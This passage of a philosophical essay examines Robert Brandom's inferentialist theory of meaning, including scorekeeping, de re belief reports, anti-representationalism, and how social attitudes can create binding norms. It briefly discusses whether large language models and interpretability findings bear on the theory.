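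Robert Stalnaker's related notion of *common ground* covers whatever all the participants accept and take one another to accept. On his view, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground, and the others can agree or refuse. After the fourth move of the mushroom conversation, neither the claim about the gills nor the claim about the ridges would be in the common ground, because Lena and Omar have each refused the other's proposal. This description is correct, but it leaves out that Lena and Omar each owe the others a defence, and that Priya has relied on a claim whose backing is now in doubt.

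Linglib's *Scorekeeping Model of Assertion*, a formal version of Brandom's theory, makes its differences from Stalnaker's theory precise. Each agent keeps a separate record of every agent's commitments and entitlements, and any two records of the same person may differ. Stalnaker's theory has no counterpart to entitlement. Intersecting the records can recover something like a common ground, but this discards the entitlements and the differences between records.

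The model deletes a commitment when the speaker fails to defend it, whereas Brandom removes only the entitlement. The difference matters because a player in his game is exposed to sanctions by having a commitment without being entitled to it. If Lena's commitment had vanished when Omar peeled off the gill, she would have had nothing to take back, and the others could not have held it against her.

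Some later theories in Lewis's tradition come closer to Brandom's. Donka Farkas and Kim Bruce (2010) supplement the common ground with a list of each speaker's own commitments and a list of the issues still under discussion. Like them, Brandom tracks individual speakers, but he also tracks whether speakers are entitled to what they say, and he does without a shared record. A linguist who wants to predict which remarks will sound odd may need neither feature. Brandom needs entitlement because he uses it to define incompatibility, which he then uses to define much of what a claim means.

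### Intentions

Brandom extends the scoring to action by treating an intention as a *practical commitment*, a commitment to making something true. If Priya intends to cook supper at seven, she is committed to being home before then, and she can't also be entitled to a plan to spend the evening at her mother's. The others can ask for her reasons, as they can when she makes a claim. Perception and action connect the game with the world in opposite directions. A competent observer reliably responds to a mushroom by making a claim about it, and a competent agent reliably responds to a commitment she acknowledges by carrying it out.

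Deference works differently for intentions than for claims. Lena's claim about the mushroom entitled Priya to make the same claim, but Priya's intention to cook doesn't entitle Omar to the same intention, since he may have no reason to cook. It does entitle him to tell people that there will be supper at seven.

Someone can also have a practical commitment without having a reason to act on it. Laurier imagines someone who is committed to killing his neighbour because he said he would, and doubts that this gives him any reason to do it. Brandom can agree, because the man isn't entitled to this commitment and ought to give it up.

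### Is there a norm between commitments?

Laurier has another reason to doubt that commitment is normative, besides its poor fit with obligation. Brandom says that anyone committed to "The sky is red" is thereby committed to "The sky is not blue". Laurier argues that this connection can't be a norm, because people can violate norms, and having the first commitment without the second is impossible rather than irrational or wrong. A person can, however, say that the sky is red and then refuse to accept that it isn't blue. That would be irrational, so the norm connects one act of acknowledging with another. Laurier concludes that Brandom should start from norms about what people acknowledge, and he doesn't see what commitment as a status would add.

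A scorekeeper can violate the norm that links one commitment to another. Once Omar has written "chanterelle" under Lena's name, he ought to write "edible" there too, but he might forget. MacFarlane explains Brandom's rules as rules about what a person who attributes one commitment ought to attribute next.

Commitment also helps explain mistakes that acknowledgement alone can't. Suppose a mathematician accepts some axioms but denies a theorem that follows from them by a two-hundred-page proof nobody has found yet. She isn't being irrational, and Laurier himself doubts that reason requires people to acknowledge the remote consequences of what they hold. Yet she has gone wrong by the standard of her own axioms, and when somebody finds the proof she will have to give something up. Brandom can explain her mistake by saying that she was committed to the theorem all along. It would be hard to explain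 if the only norms were norms of rationality between acknowledgements.

This defends the notion of commitment but does not address another of Laurier's worries. Acknowledging a claim is already a meaningful act, so if the account has to begin with acts of acknowledging, it begins with part of what Brandom set out to explain.

### Can scorekeeping come before meaning?

MacFarlane tests this worry by asking what "commitment to a claim" could mean in terms of what people do. Being obliged to *the claim that frogs are amphibians* is less clear than being obliged to pay taxes. It can't mean being obliged to assert the claim, because a speaker is also committed to the claim's infinitely many consequences, and nobody could assert them all. It might mean being obliged to show, when challenged, that one is entitled to the commitment. This is close to what Brandom says about responsibility, but it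 can't serve as a definition, because it explains commitment to a claim by mentioning entitlement to that same commitment.

Brandom's considered view is that commitments and entitlements are just things to keep score with, like strikes in baseball. A strike is a mark against the batter, not itself a permission or an obligation. Understanding what a strike is requires knowing what counts as one (swinging and missing, for example), how it affects later scoring, and what it leads to (a batter with three strikes has to give up his turn).

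MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who have never heard of commitment. Each has a notebook with a page for every player, and each page has a red column and a yellow column. When someone speaks, the scorekeepers consult a rule book and write sentences in the columns. Anyone with a sentence in her red column but not in her yellow one is liable to sanctions. These people are playing Brandom's game, with red for commitment and yellow for entitlement, but nobody would be tempted to say that having a sentence in the red column *is* an obligation to do something.

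Brandom tries to explain commitment and entitlement through the attitudes of attributing them. He starts by treating attribution as a readiness to impose sanctions. Omar attributes a commitment to Lena if he is prepared to sanction her unless she is entitled to it. MacFarlane objects that this still uses the notion of being entitled to a commitment, which Brandom hasn't explained, and he regards this as the crux. If Brandom can describe both attitudes using only notions such as being allowed to punish someone, he has explained meaning by what people do. Otherwise, his basic notions are no closer to practice than truth is.

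The philosopher Sebastian Rödl raises a similar difficulty as a dilemma. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, Brandom wants to explain notions such as belief and meaning, so his normative notions must not depend on them, but they must also not reduce to anything non-normative. Rödl argues that no notions could satisfy both conditions.

Brandom answered that making something explicit is different from reducing it to something else, and he told MacFarlane that he wasn't offering definitions. He claims only to be able to say, without using the vocabulary of meaning, what people have to *do* for that vocabulary to apply to them. The notebooks suggest that this is possible, since the scorekeepers' rules refer to sentences, columns and when to punish people, but not to what any sentence means. The two columns make sense only together, but this is no more a problem than it is for balls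 and strikes.

But this reply makes Brandom's position similar to that of Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who explained meaning by the conditions under which sentences are true. Davidson also refused to define his basic notion, truth, and thought that people understand it through its place in a larger theory of what rational speakers believe, want and do. MacFarlane argues that if Brandom's notions likewise get their sense from their place in the whole game, then their link with practice gives no reason to start from inference rather than truth. Inferring is something people do, as Brandom often points out, but so is asserting, and truth is arguably a standard for asserting correctly.

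Brandom granted in reply that someone who explains meaning by use doesn't have to be an inferentialist. So he needs another argument for starting with inference, and the most obvious place to look for one is his criticism of theories that start with representation.

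## Anti-representationalism and how claims come to be about the world

Most modern theories of meaning are *representationalist*, because they explain meaning by starting from the idea that words or thoughts stand for things. Names stand for things and predicates for properties, so "The coin is copper" is true if the coin has the property of being copper, and an inference is good if it never leads from truths to a falsehood. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, a chapter of *Articulating Reasons*, Brandom reverses this order. He treats taking a sentence to be true as being ready to use it as a premise, and defines truth as whatever good inferences preserve.

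Rorty's *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979) argues for dropping the notion of representation. Rorty held that people justify a claim by offering one another further claims, and that nobody can step outside this exchange to compare a sentence with the bare world. Dropping the notion is the strong form of *anti-representationalism*. Brandom accepts only a weaker form, in which he does not start from representation but expects to arrive at it.

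Despite the label "anti-representationalism", Brandom accepts that "The coin is copper" is about a coin and that the coin settles whether the claim is correct. He also holds that whatever can serve as a premise and a conclusion must be about something. He is even willing to say that a thermostat represents a room as cold, though it doesn't understand that the room is cold. But he denies that representation can explain understanding without being explained itself, and that every meaningful word serves to represent something. He thinks philosophers who look for the thing that "not" or "ought" stands for end up puzzled because people use these words for something other than describing the world.

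Brandom's main argument against starting with representation is that the link between a name and its bearer matters only because of what people go on to say about the bearer. This is a good reason to start with whole sentences, as Kant started with judgements. But it doesn't yet support starting with inference, because Davidson's theory also starts with whole sentences and relies on truth instead.

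Brandom could make a stronger case by comparing how much each starting point can explain. Thermostats represent without understanding, so a representationalist must explain what else understanding requires. If Brandom can start from reasoning and explain how claims come to be about things, he has the better starting point. He also needs this explanation because, in replying to the problem of holism, he assumed that a metallurgist and a novice are both talking about copper.

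### "Believes that" and "believes of"

Brandom begins by asking what people are doing when they say what somebody else is talking about. In his main example, a prosecutor tells the court that the defence attorney believes a pathological liar is a trustworthy witness. The defence attorney denies this and says he believes that the man who just testified is trustworthy. The prosecutor replies that this is exactly his point, since the evidence shows that the man who just testified is a pathological liar.

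The two lawyers agree that liars make bad witnesses. They disagree about whether this man is a liar, and the prosecutor's sentence is unfair because it hides which of them is calling him one. He could have reported the belief in either of two clearer ways:

- **"He believes *that* a pathological liar is trustworthy."** Philosophers call this report *de dicto*, "about what is said". It gives the belief in terms that the believer would accept, so here it is false.
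- **"He believes *of* a pathological liar that he is trustworthy."** This report is *de re*, "about the thing". The prosecutor picks out the witness in his own terms, and the report is true if he is right about the man.

In the second report, the prosecutor attributes to the defence attorney the commitment that the witness is trustworthy, and himself undertakes the commitment that the witness is a pathological liar. The word "of" marks which commitment belongs to whom.

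Suppose Ann takes Ben to be committed to the claim that *t* is F. By Brandom's general rule, she can then say that Ben claims that *t* is F. If she herself accepts that *t* and *u* are the same thing, she can also say that Ben claims *of u* that it is F, even if Ben has never heard of *u*. Brandom treats these as two ways of reporting the same belief, whereas many philosophers have supposed that they report two kinds of belief.

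Brandom thinks scare quotes do the reverse job. Suppose a politician praises the patriotic freedom fighters who liberated a village, and her opponent replies that those "patriotic freedom fighters" massacred everyone in it. The opponent takes responsibility for the claim about the massacre but leaves the politician responsible for the description.

People need "believes of" to learn from one another. If a healer says that drinking a liquor made from the bark of a certain tree prevents malaria, a visiting doctor may have no idea whether to believe him. But if she finds out that the liquor contains quinine, she can say that he believes of quinine that it prevents malaria, and test his claim against everything she knows about quinine. According to Brandom, knowing what a claim is about is being able to restate it this way. The same device lets a modern physicist disagree with Rutherford, even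 though he drew different conclusions from the word "electron" than she does. She can say that he believed of electrons that they orbit the nucleus, and that he was wrong about them.

Calling a claim true involves the same two attitudes. On the traditional definition, knowledge is justified true belief. When Omar says that Lena *knows* the mushroom is a chanterelle, he attributes a commitment to her and takes her to be entitled to it. He counts her belief as true by endorsing the claim himself, without needing to find some further property in the belief.

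### Answering to things

A street map of Leeds that leaves out a bridge is wrong because Leeds has the bridge, but a drawing of an imaginary town can't be wrong in this way. Brandom uses this kind of difference to connect representation with responsibility. On his view, a judgement represents whatever the person making it is responsible *to* for its correctness. If Marta tells her neighbour that the pharmacy was open, she has to answer to the neighbour for saying so, but whether she is right depends on the pharmacy. In Brandom's terms, the pharmacy has authority over her claim.

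Rorty came to object to this kind of authority. He admired the Enlightenment thinkers who based moral obligations on what people owe one another rather than on God's commands. But he thought they had left the work half finished, because they still expected beliefs to submit to Reality, which is no more human than God. Roughly, he argued that to represent something is to be answerable to it, and that only social practices make anyone answerable. The participants in those practices are people, who can ask one another for reasons. A stone can't do that, so nobody is answerable to a stone. Rorty denied that causing a belief gives a stone any authority over whether the belief is correct, but he never denied that stones exist or that tripping over one causes beliefs.

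On this argument, philosophers who treat reality as an authority have mistaken something people made for something they found. In *Précis of A Spirit of Trust* (2020), Brandom calls this kind of mistake fetishism and agrees with Rorty that people should avoid it. In *Pragmatism and Idealism* (2022), he also accepts that representing something involves being answerable to it, and that all authority comes from social practice. But he uses Hegel to argue that a practice can make people answerable to things that take no part in it.

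A village show that gives a prize for the heaviest onion illustrates how this could work. Under the rules, the reading on the scales settles who wins, but only because the villagers gave the scales that role. Still, a grower who is sure that his onion is the heaviest has to give way to the reading, even if the whole committee agrees with him. Rorty could reply that the villagers are the ones who hold the grower to the reading, and that they can change the rules next year. Both points are true, and Brandom can accept them, because this year the villagers hold the grower to the weight of an onion and not to anybody's opinion of it. Only people have to take part in the practice for this to work. But Brandom does need to explain how the villagers' attitudes can create a standard that they might all fail to meet, which is the problem of the objectivity of norms.

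### Reference, or only talk of it?

A critic can object that Brandom's account of "of" and "about" explains how people use these words but not what makes a claim about something, just as an account of how people use "poisonous" wouldn't explain what makes a mushroom poisonous. In the courtroom, the prosecutor connects the defence attorney's phrase "the man who just testified" with his own phrase "a pathological liar", but the first phrase picked out the witness before the prosecutor said anything. The rule for "believes of" lets Ann move from *t* to *u* if she accepts that they are the same thing, but it doesn't explain how either word came to stand for that thing.

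Brandom concedes part of this. He agrees that what really follows from a claim depends on which background beliefs are true, but adds that every speaker says this and has to judge from her own point of view which beliefs are true. This seems right as a description of people who report beliefs. But suppose a castaway eats some berries that she takes to be harmless, and they kill her. Her belief was about those berries even if nobody ever finds the island. Brandom would have to say that the belief was about the berries because a correct report *would* mention them, and his explanation would then depend mostly on what "correct" means.

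He has a better answer to the related worry that a castaway could have no beliefs about anything, because nobody with a different perspective is there to report them. A girl sees a stick half under water and thinks it is bent, then pulls it out and finds that it's straight. She can't be entitled to both claims, so she gives up the first and says that she had taken a straight stick to be bent. This is a "believes of" report on her own earlier belief, which she now treats as a mistaken view of the thing that her second belief gets right. Brandom finds this kind of explanation in Hegel, for whom people understand the difference between appearance and reality by discovering their errors and revising what they think. So the two perspectives can belong to one person at different times, though Brandom still thinks that she could have acquired the concept of a stick only in a community.

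The rule for "believes of" also seems too generous. In a standard example, Ralph believes that the shortest spy is a spy, as anyone who thinks there are spies might. Suppose the shortest spy is his neighbour Olga. Brandom's rule lets a counter-intelligence officer who knows this say that Ralph believes of Olga that she is a spy. Yet Ralph has never suspected Olga, and the officer would waste her time by interviewing him.

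Brandom accepts results like this. He imagines a student who claims that the largest number that isn't a sum of squares of distinct primes is the sum of at most 27 primes. The number is 17,163, so someone who knows this can say that the student made a claim about 17,163, even if the student has no idea what the number is. Brandom deals separately with reports that credit the believer with special contact with the thing, and he considers philosophers' attention to them a detour from the question of aboutness in general. But the officer's report is so odd because Ralph lacks contact with Olga. Brandom's rule identifies what a belief would be true of if it were true, which is enough for someone using the belief as evidence, but it leaves out what the believer has in mind.

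### Matching the world and touching it

Brandom has recently described the relation between thought and the world as a match between two structures. In his 2025 handout, he traces this idea to Descartes, who showed that equations can represent geometrical figures without looking like them. The equation of a circle represents the circle because relations among equations correspond to relations among figures.

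Brandom and Hlobil apply this to reasoning. "It's a rodent" implies "It's a vertebrate" because nobody can be entitled to accept the first and reject the second. A corresponding relation holds between states of the world, since combining any state in which an animal is a rodent with any state in which it isn't a vertebrate yields an impossible state. In general, premises imply a conclusion if combining any state that makes them all true with any state that makes the conclusion false yields an impossible state. The two relations have the same structure but involve different kinds of "must". A student can call an animal a rodent and deny that it's a vertebrate, though he ought not to, whereas no animal can be a rodent without being a vertebrate. Brandom calls this view *conceptual realism* because it holds that the world itself has the structure that makes thoughts conceptual.

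The match doesn't show that inference explains representation. To state the match, Hlobil and Brandom assign to each sentence the states that make it true and the states that make it false, which already connects sentences with the world. Someone who starts with representation could accept the construction and hold that representation explains inference.

A match of structures also can't determine what any particular word stands for. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that one could reinterpret "cat" to stand for cherries and adjust the other words to compensate, without changing whether any sentence is true. The same inferences would still be good. So if Brandom could appeal only to inferences between sentences, he couldn't explain why "cat" means cats.

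But his strong inferentialism also counts links to perception as part of meaning. Competent speakers say "There's a cat" when a cat walks in, and they don't say it when someone brings a bowl of cherries. This rules out Putnam's reinterpretation, but it doesn't settle which cause the word refers to. A speaker who responds reliably to cats also responds reliably to the light that cats reflect and to the images they produce on her retina. Inference helps to settle this, because "There's a cat" implies that the thing will need feeding and will still be there when someone switches off the lamp. Neither is true of light or of an image. Perception and inference together tie the word to cats much more tightly than either could alone.

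The combination also helps explain mistakes. If a horse on a dark night causes a farmer to say "There's a cow", why doesn't his word "cow" mean "cow, or horse on a dark night"? This is a well-known problem for theories that explain reference by causes alone, and Fodor worked on it for years. Brandom can answer that the farmer committed himself not only to how the animal looked but also to its having udders, horns or whatever else he expects of a cow, so he has to withdraw the claim in the morning when he sees that it is a horse.

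Representationalists, however, can also explain mistakes. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan does so by appeal to biological function. A frog's visual system evolved to find food, so it makes a mistake when the frog snaps at a lead pellet, whether or not anyone holds the frog responsible. Brandom can say that the frog, unlike the farmer, has no claim to withdraw and nothing else that it must give up as a result. This difference supports his view of what understanding involves. But Millikan's example suggests that representations can be correct or incorrect before anyone gives or asks for reasons. Brandom's argument establishes at most that *claims* represent in a way that depends on reasoning.

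### Are language models anti-representational?

Large language models seem to offer a test, because they learn mostly from text. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024, revised 2025), Arai and Tsugawa argue that Brandom's theory suits these systems better than theories based on truth conditions do. A model learns to go from "It's an apple" to "It's a fruit" without anyone giving it a rule of logic, much as Brandom's speakers make material inferences without a hidden premise. It also connects words with other words rather than with things. Arai and Tsugawa found that BERT, an older language model, strongly linked "it" to "that" and "pig" in the sentence "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy".

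They conclude from this that language models are anti-representational. A text-only model has contact with the world through its training data, people's ratings of its answers, and what users type, all of which people can alter. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably come to believe it.

This example seems to count against the conclusion. A child who grew up with dishonest textbooks might also believe that apples are rainbow-coloured, and her belief would be false because it was about apples. If the model's belief weren't about apples, it couldn't be false of them either. The same goes for the invented facts that Arai and Tsugawa cite as further evidence, since an answer can only get the facts wrong if it is about them. The example does show that a model's beliefs depend heavily on what people tell it.

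The success of language models doesn't favour inferentialism over its rivals either. A representationalist would also expect a system to learn good inferences from text, because the people who wrote the text were mostly describing the world. Arai and Tsugawa say in a footnote that models trained only on language may fit hyperinferentialism, which leaves out perception, and that models that also process images might fit Brandom's strong inferentialism. They don't think this affects their argument. But Brandom rejects hyperinferentialism for ordinary words such as "apple", so a text-only model that fits it is no evidence for his theory. Arai and Tsugawa also acknowledge that his conceptual realism is hard to combine with their view that we can learn nothing about the structure of the world from language models.

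Research on the inner workings of language models makes "anti-representational" a misleading description in another way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic prompted the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it output "Austin". Inside the model they found a pattern of activity corresponding to Texas, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues found that the same model tracks the number of characters in a line to predict where the line will break.

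Cognitive scientists would call these patterns internal representations, because they carry information about something and the system uses them to produce its answers. Arai and Tsugawa also write that these models' architecture lets them represent concepts and grammatical structure. To be consistent with this, their thesis needs to be that nothing guarantees a match between a model's internal states and the world, which is compatible with the model having many representations.

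These findings don't refute Brandom, whose theory is about what gives claims their meaning. He can accept that the brains of people who make claims also contain internal representations. If neuroscientists found brain activity that tracked the position of a chess player's queen, they would learn how the player keeps track of it, but not what makes a piece a queen, which depends on the rules of chess.

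An inferentialist might welcome the Texas experiment because Lindsey and colleagues identified the pattern partly by its place in a chain of steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and confirmed this by changing what followed from it. But they showed what the model *does* after Texas or California, while an inferential role in Brandom's sense concerns what a speaker *ought* to accept. "Sacramento" is the wrong answer to a question about Dallas, although the altered model was bound to give it. The researchers can call it wrong because they know where Dallas is and have undertaken that commitment, which the model so far has not.

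## How attitudes can create norms that bind

Brandom holds that there was no difference between what speakers infer and what they ought to infer until people began to treat one another's performances as right or wrong. People's attitudes can create obligations, as they do with promises and club rules. It is harder to see how attitudes could create the standard for using "copper" or "red". A whole community can be wrong about a metal or a colour, but it seems that a standard created by its members' attitudes should agree with those attitudes.

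### Rules and regularities

Brandom opens *Making It Explicit* by rejecting two accounts of norms, with arguments he takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to one, which he calls *regulism*, every norm is an explicit rule, and doing something correctly means applying the rule. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly to 1000, but then writes 1004 and 1008, thinking he is still doing what she asked. She could give him another rule for adding two to large numbers, but he could misapply that too. If he needed a rule for every step, including each step of applying a rule, he would need infinitely many before he could write anything. Carroll's puzzle about premises has the same form. Explicit rules are still useful, but only to people who can already apply some of them correctly without consulting others.

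On the account Brandom calls *regularism*, following a norm just means behaving in a regular way, and a mistake is a break in the pattern. Nobody has to consult anything, so the regress doesn't arise. The trouble is that any finite piece of behaviour fits many patterns. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2n, where n is the position in the series. They also fit this one, whatever number k is:

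2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) / 24

In each of the first four positions one of the brackets is zero, so everything after the plus sign is zero. In the fifth position the brackets multiply to 24, and the formula gives 10 + k. If the pupil writes 11, we can say that he departed from 2n, or that he followed the formula with k = 1. If he writes 7, he followed the formula with k = −3. Some pattern fits whatever he writes, so nothing counts as a mistake until somebody picks out one pattern that he *ought* to follow. Brandom calls this gerrymandering. A longer series doesn't help, because a formula with more brackets will fit it just as well.

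The simplest pattern can't determine which answers are correct. Adding without ever carrying is simpler than adding properly, so a pupil who never carried would be doing his sums right. The pupil's dispositions, meaning what he would write if he went on, can't determine this either. He could then never be disposed to make a mistake, but pupils obviously are when they are tired.

These replies work against attempts to explain norms as regularities, including the regularities that critics say are all a language model has, but they don't rule out every attempt to explain norms in non-normative terms. The number series shows only that norms are more than regularities. Millikan selects one pattern among many by asking which explains why a trait survived. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom lists her with Fodor as someone who accepts that words and thoughts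 can be correct or incorrect but hopes to explain this without normative vocabulary. He grants that nothing in the starting point forbids the attempt.

### Correcting and punishing

Brandom holds that norms are implicit in what people do when they treat performances as correct or incorrect. A teacher who crosses out the pupil's 11 treats it as a mistake, even if she cannot state the rule he broke. The norm depends on her response to what he writes, and the regularist left that response out.

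In the simplest cases the response is a sanction. Villagers who have no words for rules can still treat swimming in their drinking pond as incorrect by beating anyone they catch doing it. They might instead bar the swimmer from the midsummer feast. A beating hurts whatever anyone thinks, but being barred changes what he may do, and that change consists in the others treating his presence at the feast as a further offence. Brandom needs sanctions of this second kind because most penalties in conversation are like that. If someone keeps making claims she can't defend, her word eventually stops licensing anyone to do anything, as happened to the boy who cried wolf.

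A performance isn't incorrect just because people are disposed to punish it. Like a finite series of numbers, a finite record of punishments fits indefinitely many patterns. The villagers may also hit the wrong man or let the headman's son off, and we couldn't call this a mistake if their dispositions settled what was correct. Brandom therefore says that swimming is incorrect if punishing it would be *appropriate*. Since people can punish correctly or incorrectly, the account is, in his phrase, "norms all the way down".

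This resembles the regress of rules, but the villagers don't have to assess a punishment before they carry it out. Somebody only has to be able to object to it afterwards. The pupil, by contrast, had to get through infinitely many rules before he could write a number.

A harder problem is determining which norm the practice contains. In *Making It Implicit* (2003), Anandi Hattiangadi argues that Brandom's middle way fails by his own criteria and does no better than the reductive theories he criticises. In the pond example, if nobody has ever swum at night, every appropriate punishment so far fits both a ban on swimming and a ban on swimming only in daylight. Calling the punishments "appropriate" doesn't settle which ban the villagers have.

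Brandom's answer depends on who is asking. On Fossen's reading in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, an outsider who describes a practice is one more scorekeeper, and she can describe it well or badly. A visitor to the village should say that the ban covers nights too, because swimmers dirty the water just as much in the dark. Anthropologists do reason like this. But Brandom also concedes that alternative interpretations of a community will always be available, and he has no standard independent of interpretation for choosing among them. Anyone who hoped to learn how norms arise from something that isn't normative will be disappointed.

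Brandom thinks the hope is misplaced. He compares norms with possibility and necessity. Nobody could understand descriptive words such as "copper" without some grasp of what would happen to copper if someone heated it, so philosophers may use "would" and "must" without first reducing them to something else. By a parallel argument, nobody could understand descriptive words without some grasp of correct and incorrect use. According to Laurier, Gideon Rosen replied in 2001 that irreducible notions still need an account of how they work and what they mean. Laurier adds that over the past fifty years philosophers have made great progress on such an account for possibility and necessity, but far less for norms. This seems a fair reason to want more theory, but it doesn't show that Brandom's existing theory is false.

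The moral philosopher Allan Gibbard, who published a commentary on *Making It Explicit* in 1996, had already developed a different approach to norms in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He treats accepting a norm as a state of mind that evolved because it helped people to coordinate. On his view, calling an act wrong expresses such a state rather than describing a special sort of fact. A visitor could then report that the villagers accept a ban on swimming without using any "ought" of her own. If she added that they were right to punish the swimmer, she would express a norm that she herself accepts. Brandom suggests that someone might extend Gibbard's approach to language. This would remove the mystery about where norms come from, but Gibbard also faces the gerrymandering problem, because he would still have to say whether the ban the villagers accept covers all swimming or only swimming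 in daylight.

### Whose attitudes?

If attitudes create norms, it matters whose attitudes create them. Rosen's 1997 comment on the book is titled *Who Makes the Rules Around Here?*, and each of the two obvious answers has a problem. If each person's own attitudes created the norms that bind her, whatever seemed right to her would be right. If the community's attitudes created them, individuals could be wrong but the community couldn't.

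Brandom also thinks the second answer rests on a fiction. Individuals assess performances, and a community can do so only if it has meetings or representatives with the authority to speak for everyone, and that authority already requires norms.

Brandom instead looks at how individuals differ. In the dispute about the chanterelle, Omar distinguished what Lena took herself to be entitled to from what she was really entitled to, and Lena did the same with him. They shared only the practice of making this distinction, and each made it differently. Each could also apply it to their own claims, as Lena did when she gave hers up. Brandom says that every perspective includes a difference between being correct and seeming correct. What that difference is varies between perspectives, and on this view no scorecard exists apart from the ones people keep.

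Jaakko Reinikainen reasonably doubts that a structural feature of scorekeeping is enough for the objectivity that Brandom promises. Even if everyone in a group admits that they might be mistaken, this doesn't show that there is anything for them all to be mistaken about. Brandom needs to connect the difference between being right and seeming right to what the people in the group are talking about.

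### The red swatch

He makes the connection with an argument about what conflicts with what. Some philosophers explain the meaning of a sentence by the circumstances in which a speaker may properly assert it. Brandom likes this approach because it explains meaning by the rules of something people do, but it has trouble with pairs of claims like these, when Ann makes them while looking at a piece of cloth:

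1. The swatch is red.
2. I may now properly claim that the swatch is red.

Ann may assert the first claim exactly when she may assert the second. So the theory implies that the two claims have the same meaning, although one is about some cloth and the other is about Ann. The usual repair counts a claim as true if someone could properly assert it under ideal conditions, with all the evidence available. Brandom thinks this is hopeless, because either "ideal" implicitly means that the speaker has no false beliefs, which uses the notion of truth, or the extra evidence can still mislead her.

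Instead, Brandom splits proper assertion into commitment and entitlement, so that he can compare what each of the two claims is incompatible with. "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with the claim that Ann may properly assert that the swatch is red, but not with the claim that the swatch is red. (A poppy would have been a better example, since people make swatches.) Now suppose there is no swatch, and something is stimulating Ann's optic nerve exactly as a red one would. This is incompatible with the swatch's being red, but he says it is compatible with Ann's being entitled to say so, because her evidence is excellent. Since the two claims are incompatible with different things, they have different contents.

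The optic nerve example works properly only from the point of view of someone other than Ann. If Ann accepts that there is no swatch, she loses her entitlement to call it red, and she can hardly be entitled to claim that she still has that entitlement. Ben, who set up the trick, can say that Ann is entitled to her claim and that it's false. But a single mismatch is enough to show that the contents differ, and the example of a world without rational beings provides one.

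Replacing "may properly claim" with a more precise term makes no difference. Ann can find out that she is *committed* to the swatch's being red by remembering what she just said, but she has to look at the swatch to find out its colour. And nobody should conclude that the swatch is red just because somebody is *entitled* to claim that it is, at least with the kind of entitlement that human beings can get.

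We can also replace Ann with the whole human race. "Everyone is entitled to claim that the swatch is red" still rules out different claims than "The swatch is red" does. So people who call a swatch red aren't saying anything about what anyone thinks, and their claim can be false even if everyone accepts it. Brandom gets this result even though he treats commitment and entitlement as products of people's attitudes. The same is true of the onion show, where "The whole committee is sure that it's the heaviest" is compatible with "It isn't the heaviest".

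This is Brandom's best argument on the subject, and it explains how everyone can be wrong about the colour of a swatch. But it takes for granted which claims are incompatible. If everyone thought that a chanterelle could have true gills, would they be wrong about the norm for "chanterelle", or would that be their norm?

### The judge at common law

In *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, Brandom holds that concepts get all their content from their use. Past use is finite, so the gerrymandering problem arises here too. In a passage quoted in a Theopolis Institute essay, he asks how people's past use of a word could settle how they ought to use it in new cases. He answers by describing a judge at common law, where much of the law develops through decided cases rather than statutes.

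Suppose earlier judges have made innkeepers compensate guests for belongings stolen from their rooms. Now a thief takes a passenger's money from her cabin on an overnight steamer, and she sues the steamer's owner. The judge has to decide which of the old cases are precedents and which of their features mattered. If innkeepers had to pay because guests must trust them with their belongings while they sleep, the passenger should win. If they had to pay because inns stood on lonely roads where innkeepers worked with robbers, she should probably lose.

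By choosing one of these rationales, the judge changes what the old rule requires from now on, so she has authority over its content. She is also responsible to her predecessors, because she has to present her decision as what their cases required. Future judges hold her to this. When one of them gets a case about a railway sleeping car, he can follow her decision, explain why it doesn't apply, or argue that she was wrong about the inns. Canale (2025) explains in *Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning* that, on Brandom's view, judges looking back seem to discover a norm that was implicit in the old decisions all along, even though each of them makes the norm more definite for the future.

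Brandom presents this partly as an answer to Jerome Frank, an American legal realist who doubted that legal concepts constrain judges much. Frank is associated with the idea that a decision may depend on the judge's digestion. Even if a bad breakfast turned the judge against the steamship company, she still had to give a rationale, and the next judge can examine it without knowing about the breakfast.

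The model explains how everybody can be wrong about a norm at a given time. All the living judges may agree about inns, and a later judge may still show that half the cases they cite make no sense on their reading. No judge is the last, so every judge has to answer for her authority. But two later judges could each tell a coherent story about the same cases and reach opposite results. If the steamer decision is wrong only because later judges reject it, then correctness is just later opinion, but if they reject it because it was already wrong, their attitudes didn't make it wrong. Brandom wants judges both to find the norm and to make it, and he is more convincing about why a judge can't decide as she likes than about what makes one coherent story the right one.

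Canale objects that courts can settle the content of the law only because of institutional norms, which the judges in a case don't usually create themselves. These norms determine who has to give reasons about the facts, who makes the final decision, and how the proceedings run. Following the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, he adds that a court's decision binds the parties even if it's mistaken, until another court overturns it. Ordinary conversation has no such norms or binding decisions, so he concludes that, outside institutions like the courts, it remains an open question for Brandom how concepts get a determinate content.

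He is right that the analogy can't explain how disputes about ordinary words come to an end. But his point about mistaken decisions helps Brandom, because a decision can be both binding and mistaken only if something other than the court's verdict makes it mistaken. The institution determines whether the steamship company has to pay, but not whether the judge read the precedents correctly. Reading precedents is the part of her work that resembles how other people use words.

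### What the facts contribute

In 2000, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas suspected that the real source of objectivity in Brandom's account was his conceptual realism. On this view, the world consists of facts, and facts are true claims, where a "claim" is what someone could claim, not the act of claiming it. There were facts before there were people, including the fact that nobody was yet using concepts. Habermas worried that this leaves people able only to receive concepts that already exist in the world.

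In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom replies that Habermas has the explanation the wrong way round. Brandom uses social practice to explain what people are doing when they grant things authority over claims, rather than using facts to explain that authority. He thinks that talk of objective facts then "comes cheaply". His explanation relies on the difference between attributing a commitment and undertaking one, the difference between commitment and entitlement, and the way perception and action keep giving people conflicting commitments.

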